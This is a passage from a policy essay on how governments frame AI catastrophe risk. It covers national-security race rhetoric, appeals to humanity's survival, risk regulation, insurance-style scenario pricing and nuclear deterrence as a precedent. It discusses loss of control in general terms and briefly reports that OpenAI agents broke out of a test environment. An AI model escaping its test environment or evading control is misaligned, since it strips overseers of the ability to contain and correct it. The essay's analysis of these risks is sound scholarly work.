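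Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite an observation by Buzan and Wæver that helps explain why this happens so easily. Nations and civilisations tend to last longer than humanity as referent objects (the things to be protected), perhaps because they have a clear outsider, which strengthens their members' sense of belonging. Humanity has no outsider, unless people come to see AI as one.

The twenty-five documents that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded show part of the pattern. The adversary theme occurred together with militarisation 18 times and with regulation only once, while the catastrophe theme occurred with regulation 19 times and never with militarisation. Some of this contrast must reflect who was writing, because the technical organisations talked most about catastrophe and the security bodies talked most about adversaries. Yet militarisation accounted for 43.7 percent of the coded passages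 in a report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress and not for the armed forces. These figures measure language, and a government that often talks about adversaries may still regulate its own companies.

The security label can change the remedy even if it makes leaders more worried about catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that a government's concern about AI catastrophe has a weight of 10 and its concern about the rival has a weight of 30, so catastrophe has a quarter of the total. The label then triples concern about catastrophe, to 30, but multiplies concern about the rival by five, to 150. Catastrophe's share falls to 30 out of 180, or a sixth. The share falls whenever the label multiplies concern about the rival by more than it multiplies concern about catastrophe.

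Whether the absolute weight or the share matters more depends on the decision. A higher absolute weight helps a government hire a hundred inspectors, because it can take the money from roads or farm subsidies. But the share matters more for a delay, which reduces one danger while increasing the other. Suppose six months of testing would remove 40 percent of the concern about catastrophe and add 10 percent to the concern about the rival. Before the label, testing removes 4 points of concern and adds 3, so the government requires it. After the label, testing removes 12 points and adds 15, so the government drops the requirement.

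A state could therefore pay for excellent safety research and still rush its most dangerous systems into use. Nobody has measured these multipliers for a real government. They are probably less favourable for loss of control, which has no human enemy, than for bioterrorism.

### The dispute over *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued openly for national securitization in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Like Hendrycks and his co-authors, he believed that AI systems would take over AI research and that the resulting superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage. He expected this within a few years, so he wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He expected the American government to take charge of the most advanced work, in what he called the Project, and thought the government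 would be a better guardian than private companies.

Aschenbrenner also considered loss of control. He believed that researchers could solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, but that they might need extra time just when AI was improving fastest. A country with a lead of one or two years could spend an additional six months on the problem and stay ahead, while a lead of one or two months would be too short. Good security would protect the lead, which a rival could wipe out overnight by stealing the latest model. He therefore thought that moving fast early on would let the United States be careful later, when it mattered most.

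Theory partly supports him. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a model by Stafford and co-authors that combines features of nuclear arms races and patent races. In that model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, which favours a clear lead. But spending on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Extra time for alignment would help much less if the Project responded to each safety advance by going faster.

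Critics who drew on Sears answered in 2024 that Aschenbrenner's essay would help create the race it described. The text leans towards the national narrative. Aschenbrenner mentions national security 31 times and humanity 6 times, and only one of his seven uses of "existential" clearly refers to a danger AI poses to humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also classify the essay as threat-based national securitization. They note that he names the "free world" as the thing to protect, with the United States as its representative and China as the main danger.

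The critics first argued that if superintelligence turned out to cost more than companies could pay, it might arrive much later unless someone convinced governments that their survival depended on it, as Aschenbrenner was trying to do. Companies have since paid for far larger data centres without any such Project, so this objection is now somewhat weaker. The critics also pointed out that governments can believe they are in a race when they are not. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead. The Manhattan Project carried on after Germany's atomic bomb programme had failed.

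Their best argument is that a country that had raced to gain a lead would find it hard to slow down afterward. Aschenbrenner needs the government to treat AI as a matter of national survival for long enough to get ahead, and then to slow down deliberately while a rival catches up. By then the Project would have a large budget and a staff whose careers had depended on speed, and its supporters would have spent years arguing that delay was intolerable. Slowing down would require desecuritization at perhaps the tensest moment of the contest. That could happen, particularly if the AI systems themselves had begun to frighten people, but Aschenbrenner gives little reason to count on it. He also dismisses a pause in development as "clearly not the way" without much argument.

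His defenders reply that the race exists whatever politicians call it. Companies compete for customers and researchers, and China had announced its ambition to lead the world in AI years before the essay appeared. They argue that if neither a pause nor an agreement between the great powers is likely, the United States might as well stay ahead, with security officials who understand the danger. For this reason, some people who fear loss of control came to favour working with those officials, hoping to influence politicians who had no patience with talk of AI safety.

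The defenders are right that one essay did not start the competition. But a government that joins can make it more reckless, because it brings money and secrecy that companies lack and provokes other governments. A two-year lead is worth much less if China learns of the Project and responds by starting its own.

China might also attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, because the fear MAIM relies on would give Chinese leaders reason to strike before the Project succeeded. Hiding the Project would not reliably prevent an attack, because even with isolated computers and intense surveillance of staff, an employee might make a mistake, accept a bribe or change sides. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of attack will keep both sides from racing, but a government already convinced that it must win may decide to race anyway.

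### Race rhetoric and safety standards

Worry about the language of racing is older than Aschenbrenner's essay. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of describing AI development as a race as well as those of an actual race. They warned that developers could cut corners on safety and that the risk of conflict could grow. They also accepted that the language reflected real changes, such as China's ambitions and the competition between companies for a small pool of talented researchers. They were writing about possible harms, before anyone could have measured them.

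"Arms race" is a questionable description of AI competition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that scholars tend to reject the term for AI as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a particular weapon. They do agree that a broader technology race could include an arms race in military AI. The distinction matters because a government that treats all AI as weaponry may exempt medical or financial software from safety rules without gaining any military advantage.

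In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines how companies and politicians use the AI race as an argument against regulation. He calls their position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. In 2025, OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". That year, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws said the US would lose to China without it. The House passed the ban, but it never became law.

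These examples show that people make the argument and that it can win a vote, but they are weaker evidence that it changes policy. Companies have commercial reasons to oppose regulation, and they would probably have talked about jobs or innovation if they could not point to China. The ban's failure also suggests that many legislators did not think a race justified it.

Abiri then argues that the sacrifice would make sense only if a lead lasted, regulation seriously slowed developers down, and arriving first made the country safer. He cites the narrowing performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, as evidence that a lead would not last. This is also a problem for Aschenbrenner, whose plan needs a lead of a year or more. But similar test scores can hide larger differences in practical use, and at the end of 2026 the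 best Chinese models available for download were still some months behind the leading American ones, though a lead of that length leaves little time for six months of careful work.

Abiri's argument about the cost of regulation relies partly on environmental rules, which did not destroy the car industry and may have encouraged electric cars. The comparison is uncertain because a few months matter much more in AI. His case against the remaining assumption is stronger. Without safeguards, AI could help foreign governments spread disinformation and small groups make biological weapons, and developers might release systems that nobody could control. Abiri accepts that AI is a national security problem and regards that as a reason for stricter rules. He objects to the race, so a government could agree with him and still call AI a security problem.

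*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) is about the standards people use to judge whether a system is safe. It compares today's AI developers with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and thought President Truman was right to use it. In the middle of the Cold War, Starr helped found the formal analysis of technological risk. He wanted technical experts to estimate the danger and society to then decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life.

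Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have abandoned this division of labour. They say developers use the supposed race with China to set their own standards of acceptable risk, and to hurry AI into military use before it has met the requirements that apply to other critical equipment. Unreliable systems would give adversaries new weaknesses to exploit, so a policy meant to strengthen the United States would weaken it. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably be suspicious of Sears's humanity narrative too, because they consider talk of existential risk speculative and see it as another excuse for lowering standards.

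The United States developed strict safety analysis during an arms race, so the comparison with Starr suggests that security framing doesn't always make a country reckless. But Starr proposed his limits for power stations. The superpowers were racing to build weapons, and they exploded hundreds of them in the open air despite the fallout. A country that is generally careful with a technology may well be careless with the part it thinks will decide the contest. For AI, that part would be the most advanced models, which are also the most likely to escape control.

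Governments also respond to the security label in different ways. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, argues that institutions shape what governments do once officials treat AI as a threat. Chinese officials see such threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and respond with comprehensive, state-directed regulation. Rules designed to protect stability may do little about loss of control, and China can regulate at home while competing hard abroad. Even so, its example shows that a government can treat AI as a security matter and still regulate its own companies.

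National interest may even be an argument against racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that the United States and China both have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence. In this reasoning, the nation is still what is being protected, but the threat is the race itself. Members of a defence committee could accept it without putting humanity above their country, provided they believed the other side had reached the same conclusion.

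## Two alternatives: protecting humanity as a whole, and ordinary risk regulation

People who distrust the national security label have proposed two alternatives. One still presents AI as an existential threat but seeks to protect humanity as a whole rather than the nation. The other gives up emergency politics and would have governments manage AI much as they manage the risks from medicines, aircraft or floods.

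### Making humanity the referent object

Buzan and Wæver introduced macrosecuritization in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). Until then the Copenhagen School had concentrated on states and similar groups. Claims about threats to all of humanity have more trouble finding an audience, but Buzan and Wæver thought that a few of them had shaped world politics. During the Cold War, for instance, governments treated local coups and strikes as episodes in a worldwide struggle and paid less attention to dangers that did not fit it.

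Their other examples were the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the American-led war on terror. Vuori explains in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024) that such claims can be universal in different ways. Some promote a way of life that supposedly suits everyone, as Marxism did, while others warn of physical destruction that would spare nobody. Warnings of AI catastrophe are of the second kind, like warnings of nuclear war. Aschenbrenner's appeal to the "free world" is closer to Cold War claims, because it uses universal language to support one side.

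Buzan and Wæver were mainly describing how these claims work, while Sears wanted governments to act on one. He called his policy of putting humanity's survival first "existential security". It covers human-made dangers that could end civilisation or the species. The tribute *Nathan Sears* includes artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) among these dangers. States would share responsibility with global institutions, and would protect humanity by jointly restraining themselves and making their societies more resilient.

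Sears also wanted governments to plan security policy generations ahead. Doing so would overcome short political horizons, but he gives them little new reason to do it. Their leaders would still face their own voters every few years.

The best-known attempt to present AI this way is the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as macrosecuritization based on a threat, because it mentions extinction and implies that normal measures are not enough. That classification is debatable, since the statement names no enemy and proposes no particular measure. Those omissions may be why people with very different views could sign it.

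The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, have been more specific. In Beijing in March 2024, participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and recommended joint technical research and an international system of governance, but no emergency powers. Scientists can therefore make humanity the referent object and still favour fairly ordinary regulation.

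### Who would act for humanity

National law usually lets a government declare an emergency and take on extra powers. Vuori points out that the world as a whole has almost nothing equivalent. A pandemic declaration by the World Health Organization comes fairly close, but international declarations of a climate emergency mostly record that the problem is serious. If AI systems escaped control and copied themselves into data centres in several countries, no official would have the authority to switch them all off.

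That leaves the decision to the great powers, as Sears pointed out, and agreement among them is fragile. During the Covid-19 pandemic, public debate came to treat a danger to everyone as a national one, according to *Progressive and Regressive Securitisation*. Governments competed for masks and then for vaccines. Yet the pandemic was a fairly favourable case for cooperation, because no government expected the virus to make its country stronger, whereas many leaders expect AI to do so.

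Campaigners may achieve more by making more modest claims. Vuori judges that the movement behind the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons achieved more by describing what the weapons do to people than others had by warning of the end of civilisation. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, applies Sears's approach to nuclear weapons and comes close to the idea of positive linkage. He thinks existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their national security, since a nuclear war would destroy them along with everyone else. He argues that they have not done so partly because nuclear weapons have become part of how these states see themselves. If he is right, advocates cannot simply replace the nation with humanity as the referent object. They would have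 to convince each government that protecting humanity also protects its own country.

### Who gets to speak for humanity

A world authority that could act would raise a different worry. Hobson and Corry (2023), responding to Sears in *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*, doubt that humanity has a single interest, because some people are far more exposed to disasters than others and some contribute far more to causing them. Whoever claims to speak for everyone also decides whose interests count. They fear that existential security would become the work of "a global security elite" that extends the existing hierarchy of states, and add that governments have often justified wars as protecting human life.

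If the United States and China agreed that, for humanity's sake, only their own supervised laboratories could train the most powerful models, this might well reduce the danger of losing control of AI. It would also make every other country dependent on two governments that had not consulted it. Hobson and Corry's objection helps explain why India or Brazil might reject such an agreement, though it does not prove that the agreement would be wrong. The rule would fail if enough capable countries stayed outside it.

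The powers involved could also grow very large. Hobson and Corry cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered how to stop a small group from destroying civilisation with some future technology. His suggestions included surveillance of practically everyone on Earth.

Vuori notes that appeals to global security often hide who is making them, so a private or national interest looks like everybody's. Some critics believe the hidden interest behind talk of AI extinction is commercial. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about enormous future harm, which makes present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes seem minor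 and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made.

Kayser-Bril points out that several executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and that none of them observed it. He also notes that the European Commission's 2021 documents on AI risk did not mention the collapse of society, but in September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. These events fit his theory, but ordinary lobbying that never mentioned extinction could also explain them. He thinks a secret plan is unlikely and suspects that executives simply noticed how well the story worked.

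Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found many bold claims with little support, and a tendency to describe machines as if they were people. Few of the papers considered who owns the technology or how society uses it. The researchers want regulators to focus on ownership and use, which they regard as prerequisites for any future catastrophe. They searched two academic databases in September 2024, so the review could not cover later incidents such as the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment.

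Their own paper also describes a case that is hard to reconcile with the commercial explanation. The Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that its supporters justified by the danger of catastrophe. The bill would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made large developers legally liable. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Warnings have also come from employees whose companies would probably have preferred them to stay quiet. Rozen (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Call for New AI Rules After Anthropic Researchers' Safety Warnings* that members of Congress demanded regulation in September 2026 after an Anthropic researcher went public with his fears.

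Kayser-Bril is probably right that some executives have found talk of extinction convenient, especially when politicians responded with voluntary rules. But it has also led to proposals that would cost companies a lot, and an executive's motive for repeating a warning is poor evidence about whether the warning is true.

### Treating AI as a risk to manage

Governments can regulate present harms without ignoring catastrophe if they treat catastrophe as a risk to manage. *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) distinguishes a threat, which leads directly to harm, from a risk, which is a set of conditions that could allow harm later. Officials defend against a threat such as an army at the border, but they manage a risk such as houses on a flood plain by moving the houses or raising the levee. Corry argued that presenting something as a risk differs from presenting it as a threat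 and leads to different policies, in reply to scholars who had claimed that talk of risk simply makes emergency measures permanent.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use a comparison that Mark Rhinard and co-authors developed for climate policy, with ordinary politics as a third category. The last row here adds AI examples.

| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based securitization | Ordinary politics |
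|---|---|---|---|
| What officials claim | An existential threat is about to do direct harm | Present conditions could lead to harm | The problem is manageable and open to compromise |
| What they aim for | Defence against the threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance with other goals |
| What they can justify | Secrecy and exceptional powers | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs |
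| Example | Seizing a data centre without a court order | Requiring a wide safety margin before a model's release | Weighing the cost of tests against cheaper medical care |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk management for three reasons. It suits dangers that nobody can eliminate, because it calls for steady planning instead of a permanent crisis. It does not require an enemy, so rival states can adopt similar rules without accusing each other. Agencies can also start with the regulatory tools they already have. The two researchers hope that AI could eventually pass from risk-based securitization into ordinary politics.

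They admit that this has drawbacks. People may feel constantly insecure and accept more monitoring, or they may grow so used to the danger that they stop noticing it. Rival states would still have to trust each other, and the rules would have to keep up with the technology. Hobson and Corry warn that if security policy also covers risks, security measures could spread further than anyone intended, because there is no end to the things that might go wrong.

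The preference for risk management rests on theory and an analysis of official language, not on a comparison of results. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, one of the main American examples, when he took office. The order's calmer language did not prevent this, though he might have revoked a more alarming order too.

Catastrophe is also hard for risk regulators to deal with because they usually learn from accidents. Flying became safer partly because investigators studied crashes and made airlines correct what had gone wrong. Nobody could investigate a loss of control that ended in extinction, so regulators would have to learn from imagined disasters instead.

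### Pricing disasters that have not happened

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying part of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created in 2002. Under the programme, certain insurers must offer businesses cover against terrorism, and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. Since 2016 the US Treasury has also run an annual "data call", in which it asks insurers to estimate what a hypothetical attack would cost. Taking part has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers.

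The scenarios are specific. In one, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta at eleven on a Tuesday morning, and insurers receive the coordinates and wind direction. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists fly a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers estimate the property damage, lost business and disability claims, then work out how much of the total they would pay and how much the government would owe. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, the total was more than $240 billion. The programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

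Carpenter and his co-authors want a similar exercise for AI catastrophes, and they worked out the theory in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025). They want to correct what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of judging future dangers only by past ones. One team writes detailed scenarios. A separate team of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimates how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then combine the results. The teams are separate because people who have just invented a vivid disaster may overestimate its chances.

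In the simplest version of the model, the total loss up to time t is X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t), where N(t) is the number of disasters so far and each Z is the damage from one of them. If disasters happen at an average rate of λ a year, the expected yearly loss is λ multiplied by the average damage. Someone who relied only on history would set λ at zero for AI catastrophes, since none has happened.

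Suppose underwriters instead estimate, to use invented figures, that one scenario has a 1 in 100 chance each year of costing $50 billion and another has a 1 in 500 chance of costing $1 trillion. The expected losses are $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year, or $2.5 billion in total. A finance minister can compare that total with other items in next year's budget, which is much harder to do with a catastrophe that might come in the 2040s. Carpenter and colleagues add that the exercise should calm excessive fears, because underwriters would give little weight to a disaster that nobody could explain in plausible detail.

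They accept that an AI disaster, unlike most terrorist attacks, could be worldwide and could set off other disasters. They reply that insurers already know how to estimate the cost of epidemics and cyberattacks, whatever the cause, and that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in late 2001. This reply is more convincing about damage than about probability. An insurer can estimate what a week without cloud computing would cost, but has little basis for deciding whether the chance of a loss of control causing it is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

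CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers as ready to exclude some or all uses of AI from business policies because the risks are too varied and obscure to price. It is also uncertain whether insurance would make developers more careful. Two academics, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, think liability insurers are unlikely to set prices that reward safety, but a post by LawAI defends the idea against their criticism. Even if Schwarcz and Wolff are right, the data call could be useful, since it does not require anyone to sell AI insurance. But politicians can more easily ignore an estimate that nobody has to pay.

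The method does not work for extinction. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory scheme in which the government would insure large AI developers against disaster and charge them according to the risk. One reason for such a scheme is that governments usually end up paying for disasters anyway. Trout concedes that this reason does not apply to existential risks, because no government could pay for them either. If underwriters left extinction out, their total would be too low, and if they gave it an enormous price, it would outweigh every other scenario. Pricing is therefore most useful for very large disasters from which a country could still recover.

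### What would make a government act

Risk regulation still needs a government that wants to regulate. Carpenter and his co-authors offer terrorism insurance as a way to avoid waiting for a disaster, but Congress created it only after the attacks of 11 September. Before then, standard commercial policies covered terrorism (Hemenway 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). The programme also deals with the enemy in a "war on terror" that the United States had already declared. It uses the methods of ordinary risk management, but much of the urgency behind it came from a security threat.

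Climate policy may have depended on alarm in a similar way. Methmann and Rothe, in *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), found that apocalyptic language about the climate mostly led to risk management and seldom to emergency measures. The case for risk management then depended on the same language. If AI follows that pattern, regulators may need the talk of catastrophe that many of them would like to avoid.

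Once a programme exists, however, it can last with little opposition. The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to renew the terrorism insurance programme (Recamara 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*). By the end of September 2026, both chambers had approved seven-year extensions, which are longer than a presidential term, although they still had to agree on details (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). The programme probably lasts partly because insurers and property owners benefit from it every year, even when no attack occurs. A rule against losing control of AI would have no such obvious group of beneficiaries.

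Some regulators can act without new laws or a security label. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has begun examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over the safety of their products, according to *FTC Probing OpenAI, Anthropic Over Product Safety Concerns* (Nylen, 2026). Like an intelligence agency, the commission has permanent staff. But it is used to judging whether products harm or mislead customers, so it is not an obvious choice for deciding whether a company should build a system that might escape human control.

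A frightening event that falls well short of catastrophe can also get a government's attention. Carpenter and colleagues recall that in April 2026 the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in leading banks to discuss the dangers of Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model. Even some officials who had favoured light regulation began to consider requiring companies to get approval before releasing such models. The Anthropic researcher's warning had a similar effect on Congress in September.

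Such events give a government with a short horizon a reason to act now, but the reason may not last. Flood protection became a lower priority for New Orleans voters within three years of Katrina. Supporters of risk regulation would need to set up something permanent, such as an agency or a compulsory annual exercise, before politicians lost interest. They would also have to compete with security officials for control of the issue. President Trump appointed his director of national intelligence as AI czar in October 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Names Intelligence Chief Clayton as AI Czar, to Head Task Force* (2026).

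## Whether nuclear deterrence shows that states can give lasting weight to an unlikely disaster

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by keeping the ability to retaliate. The United States has relied on it for more than seventy years, and Britain and France for more than sixty, through many changes of government. This is the most encouraging precedent for the idea that governments will plan further ahead if they treat AI catastrophe as a security threat, because three democracies have kept paying to prevent a war that was unlikely in any one term of office. But they may have done so because deterrence also gives leaders something they want now, which most precautions against AI catastrophe would not.

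### How the commitment survives elections

Much of nuclear deterrence goes on every day, whether or not politicians think about it. American missile crews work shifts in underground control centres, and Britain has kept at least one armed submarine at sea at all times since 1969. A leader who wants a new levee has to persuade people to build it, whereas a new British prime minister inherits a submarine already on patrol. To end the patrols, the prime minister would have to order it home and take the blame if anything then went wrong.

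Submarines and missiles also take so long to design and build that one government's decision commits several later ones. The Congressional Budget Office's *Approaches for Managing the Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2017 to 2046* projected modernisation costs over a period that includes seven presidential elections. A president who wants to stop part of the programme may fail. The Biden administration tried to cancel a new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile in 2022, but Congress required the Pentagon to develop it.

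*Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025), the latest edition of a report the Congressional Budget Office publishes every two years, estimates that American nuclear forces will cost $946 billion over the decade, or about $95 billion a year, if the government carries out its plans. Of this, $357 billion is for operating and supporting the forces, $309 billion is for new missiles, submarines, aircraft and warheads, and $151 billion is for modernising laboratories, communications and early-warning systems. The office added the remaining $129 billion because such programmes usually exceed their budgets. The total may still be too low because, as Landay reported for Reuters, it leaves out an 81 percent cost overrun on the Sentinel, the new land-based missile.

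The estimates have risen under presidents of both parties. The Congressional Budget Office expected the Obama administration's plans to cost $348 billion from 2015 to 2024. Its *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028* put the cost of the first Trump administration's plans at $494 billion. Inflation explains some of the increase, and each estimate covers a later stage of the building programme. Even after adjusting for inflation, $95 billion a year is well over a hundred times what the federal government spent on preparing for natural disasters in the years that Healy and Malhotra studied.

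Some local economies depend on spending on nuclear weapons. Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming have missile bases, which their senators have long defended, and the weapons laboratories employ thousands of people in New Mexico and California. Voters there would notice a base closing, even if they seldom think about nuclear war. Mian and Pelopidas (2022) quote the historian E. P. Thompson, who saw the society that researches, builds and justifies a weapons system as part of that system. Walker (2020) writes of nuclear "embeddedness", one of several terms social scientists use for strong and lasting resistance to change.

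A visible enemy makes the spending easier to defend. The Council on Geostrategy's *Rebuilding the ladder*, which considers how to strengthen Britain's nuclear forces, lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as adversaries and ranks Russia as the most acute threat. After the Cold War, when the enemy had faded, the United States stopped fielding new kinds of nuclear weapon but maintained the old ones, and by 2014 nuclear forces took only 3.9 percent of defence funding. The Congressional Budget Office expects that share to reach 9.1 percent in 2031. Routine was apparently enough to preserve the forces through two quiet decades. Spending has grown recently partly because nearly every system now needs refurbishing or replacing, but the US government also cited a growing nuclear threat when it updated its strategy in 2024.

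### A benefit that arrives at once

Nuclear deterrence brings immediate benefits, unlike a levee, which costs money now and may help only later, if ever. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, calls deterrence a "front-loaded good", a term the philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied to fossil fuels. States with nuclear weapons gain status and, many people believe, a lower risk of conventional war. The main harm would be a nuclear war, which will probably happen after today's leaders have died, if one happens at all.

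Rendall thinks the yearly chance of nuclear war is probably closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. At one in a hundred, the chance of a war is about 4 percent over a four-year term and 63 percent over a century.

An invented example shows why a leader might accept a lower chance of war in exchange for a much deadlier one. Suppose that without nuclear weapons, a major war would have a 2 percent chance of starting each year and would kill 50 million people. With them, the yearly chance falls to 0.5 percent, but the war would kill 2 billion. The chance of a four-year term without war rises from 0.98⁴, or about 92 percent, to 0.995⁴, or about 98 percent, but expected deaths rise from 1 million a year to 10 million. A leader who cares only about avoiding war in the next four years should want the weapons. If the real figures are similar, deterrence has lasted because it suits short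 political horizons, so it is poor evidence that treating a danger as a security threat can lengthen them.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, uses this bargain to explain why states still have nuclear weapons. It starts with the disagreement in the 1940s over how dangerous the bomb was. Many scientists and politicians called for international control of atomic energy, but Truman was only half convinced and Stalin apparently never considered it. Washington, at least, had been warned of the danger. As Mian and Pelopidas recount, the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, sent Truman a memo about the nearly finished bomb in April 1945, and those who began the nuclear programme understood that it could end in catastrophe.

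The article treats the early disagreement as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to give up before people agree that it is dangerous. The 1946 attempt at international control came in that early period, when agreement was hardest to reach.

Lock-in also depends on who bears the risk. Present citizens and leaders get most of the benefits of deterrence, while other countries and later generations bear most of the expected harm. The next generation inherits the weapons and faces the same choice, so it may also decide that keeping them is worth the risk. This could continue until a nuclear war happens, even if each generation acts rationally in its own interest.

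The argument assumes that nuclear weapons make war less frequent. Rendall argues in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* that keeping them forever is foolish if they do not prevent war, and that if they do, it exploits the people who will have to live with the eventual disaster. He may overstate the exploitation, because later generations also benefit from deterrence, as people born in the 1980s did if it prevented a third world war in the 1960s.

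### Fear that seldom becomes a priority

The lock-in article draws on Jonathan Wiener's idea of the "tragedy of the uncommons", from a 2016 paper of that name. In the better-known tragedy of the commons, herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding another cow. They can see the grass thinning, and may agree on limits before it is gone. A rare catastrophe gives people no such chance to learn. Wiener argues that they neglect it because no example comes to mind and because huge numbers of deaths leave them numb. The law is also little help, since a large enough disaster may leave no court to punish anyone.

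Rendall illustrates the numbness with an experiment in which people judged a war with eight times the death toll of another to be only twice as large. He adds that long periods without an accident make people complacent, and cites NASA officials who worried less about small flaws in the space shuttle after each successful flight, until Challenger exploded in 1986.

Surveys from the same decade show that many Americans feared nuclear war but cared more about other problems. When Howard Schuman and colleagues asked people in 1986 why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common answer was that it was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment, inflation and budget cuts were problems "here and now". Others said they could do nothing about it. In one study of University of New Hampshire students, 44 percent put the chance of nuclear war before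 2000 at 50 percent or more, and 88 percent did not expect or want to survive one. Only 12 percent took part in any activity directly related to the arms race, although more than half were involved in other causes.

Much the same seems true more recently. In two online surveys in 2018, Americans put their lifetime chance of being a victim of a nuclear attack in some way at close to 50 percent. Yet in the spring of 2022, with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in the news, Americans still named inflation as the country's biggest problem. Asking people about nuclear war may produce some of the fear they report. Rendall mentions European research in which 80 percent of people at least partly agreed that nuclear war frightened them, while 39 percent at least partly agreed that they had never seriously worried about it.

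Nuclear forces kept their funding even though most voters were not thinking about them. This helps the case for the security label, because its advocates would not need to keep the public frightened of AI for fifty years if they could set up lasting institutions while people were paying attention. But public fear did not push governments towards removing the danger. Americans who perceive a greater threat of nuclear attack more strongly favour keeping nuclear weapons. Americans and Russians tend to like the idea of disarmament by all sides but doubt it is feasible, mainly because they expect other countries to prevent it. People who fear AI could reason the same way and ask their government to build more of it.

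The clearest exception among leaders was Mikhail Gorbachev, whose offers to the West in the late 1980s came partly from economic trouble and partly from a deep fear of nuclear war. He never faced a general election while he ran the Soviet Union, so his example is weak evidence of what would motivate an elected leader.

### Routines and blind spots

Lewis-Jones thinks that states also depend on deterrence for psychological reasons. He uses the idea of ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is, as distinct from its need to survive. Repeated practices provide that stability even when they are dangerous. An American president who reviews the nuclear forces and warns Moscow confirms that the United States is a great power and that Russia is its rival. Disarming would unsettle both beliefs. Lewis-Jones points out that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that nobody could win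 a nuclear war, yet their governments kept relying on the threat of one. He concludes that survival cannot be guiding them.

That conclusion goes too far, because a government can believe that everyone would be safer without nuclear weapons and still think it suicidal to give up its own first. The theory is also hard to test, since almost any long-standing policy could count as part of a state's identity. It is more useful for explaining why governments seldom re-examine deterrence, because officials who have spent their careers running a system are unlikely to ask whether the country still needs it.

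*Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden's history of how the US government predicted the damage from nuclear weapons, describes a more concrete blind spot. Fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima, but for more than half a century American war plans counted only the damage from blast. Eden traces this to the Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing, which led the Air Force to ask how to knock down particular buildings, pay for research on blast, and become very good at predicting blast damage. Planners thought fire was too variable to calculate, so they did little research on it, and the lack of research then seemed to confirm this.

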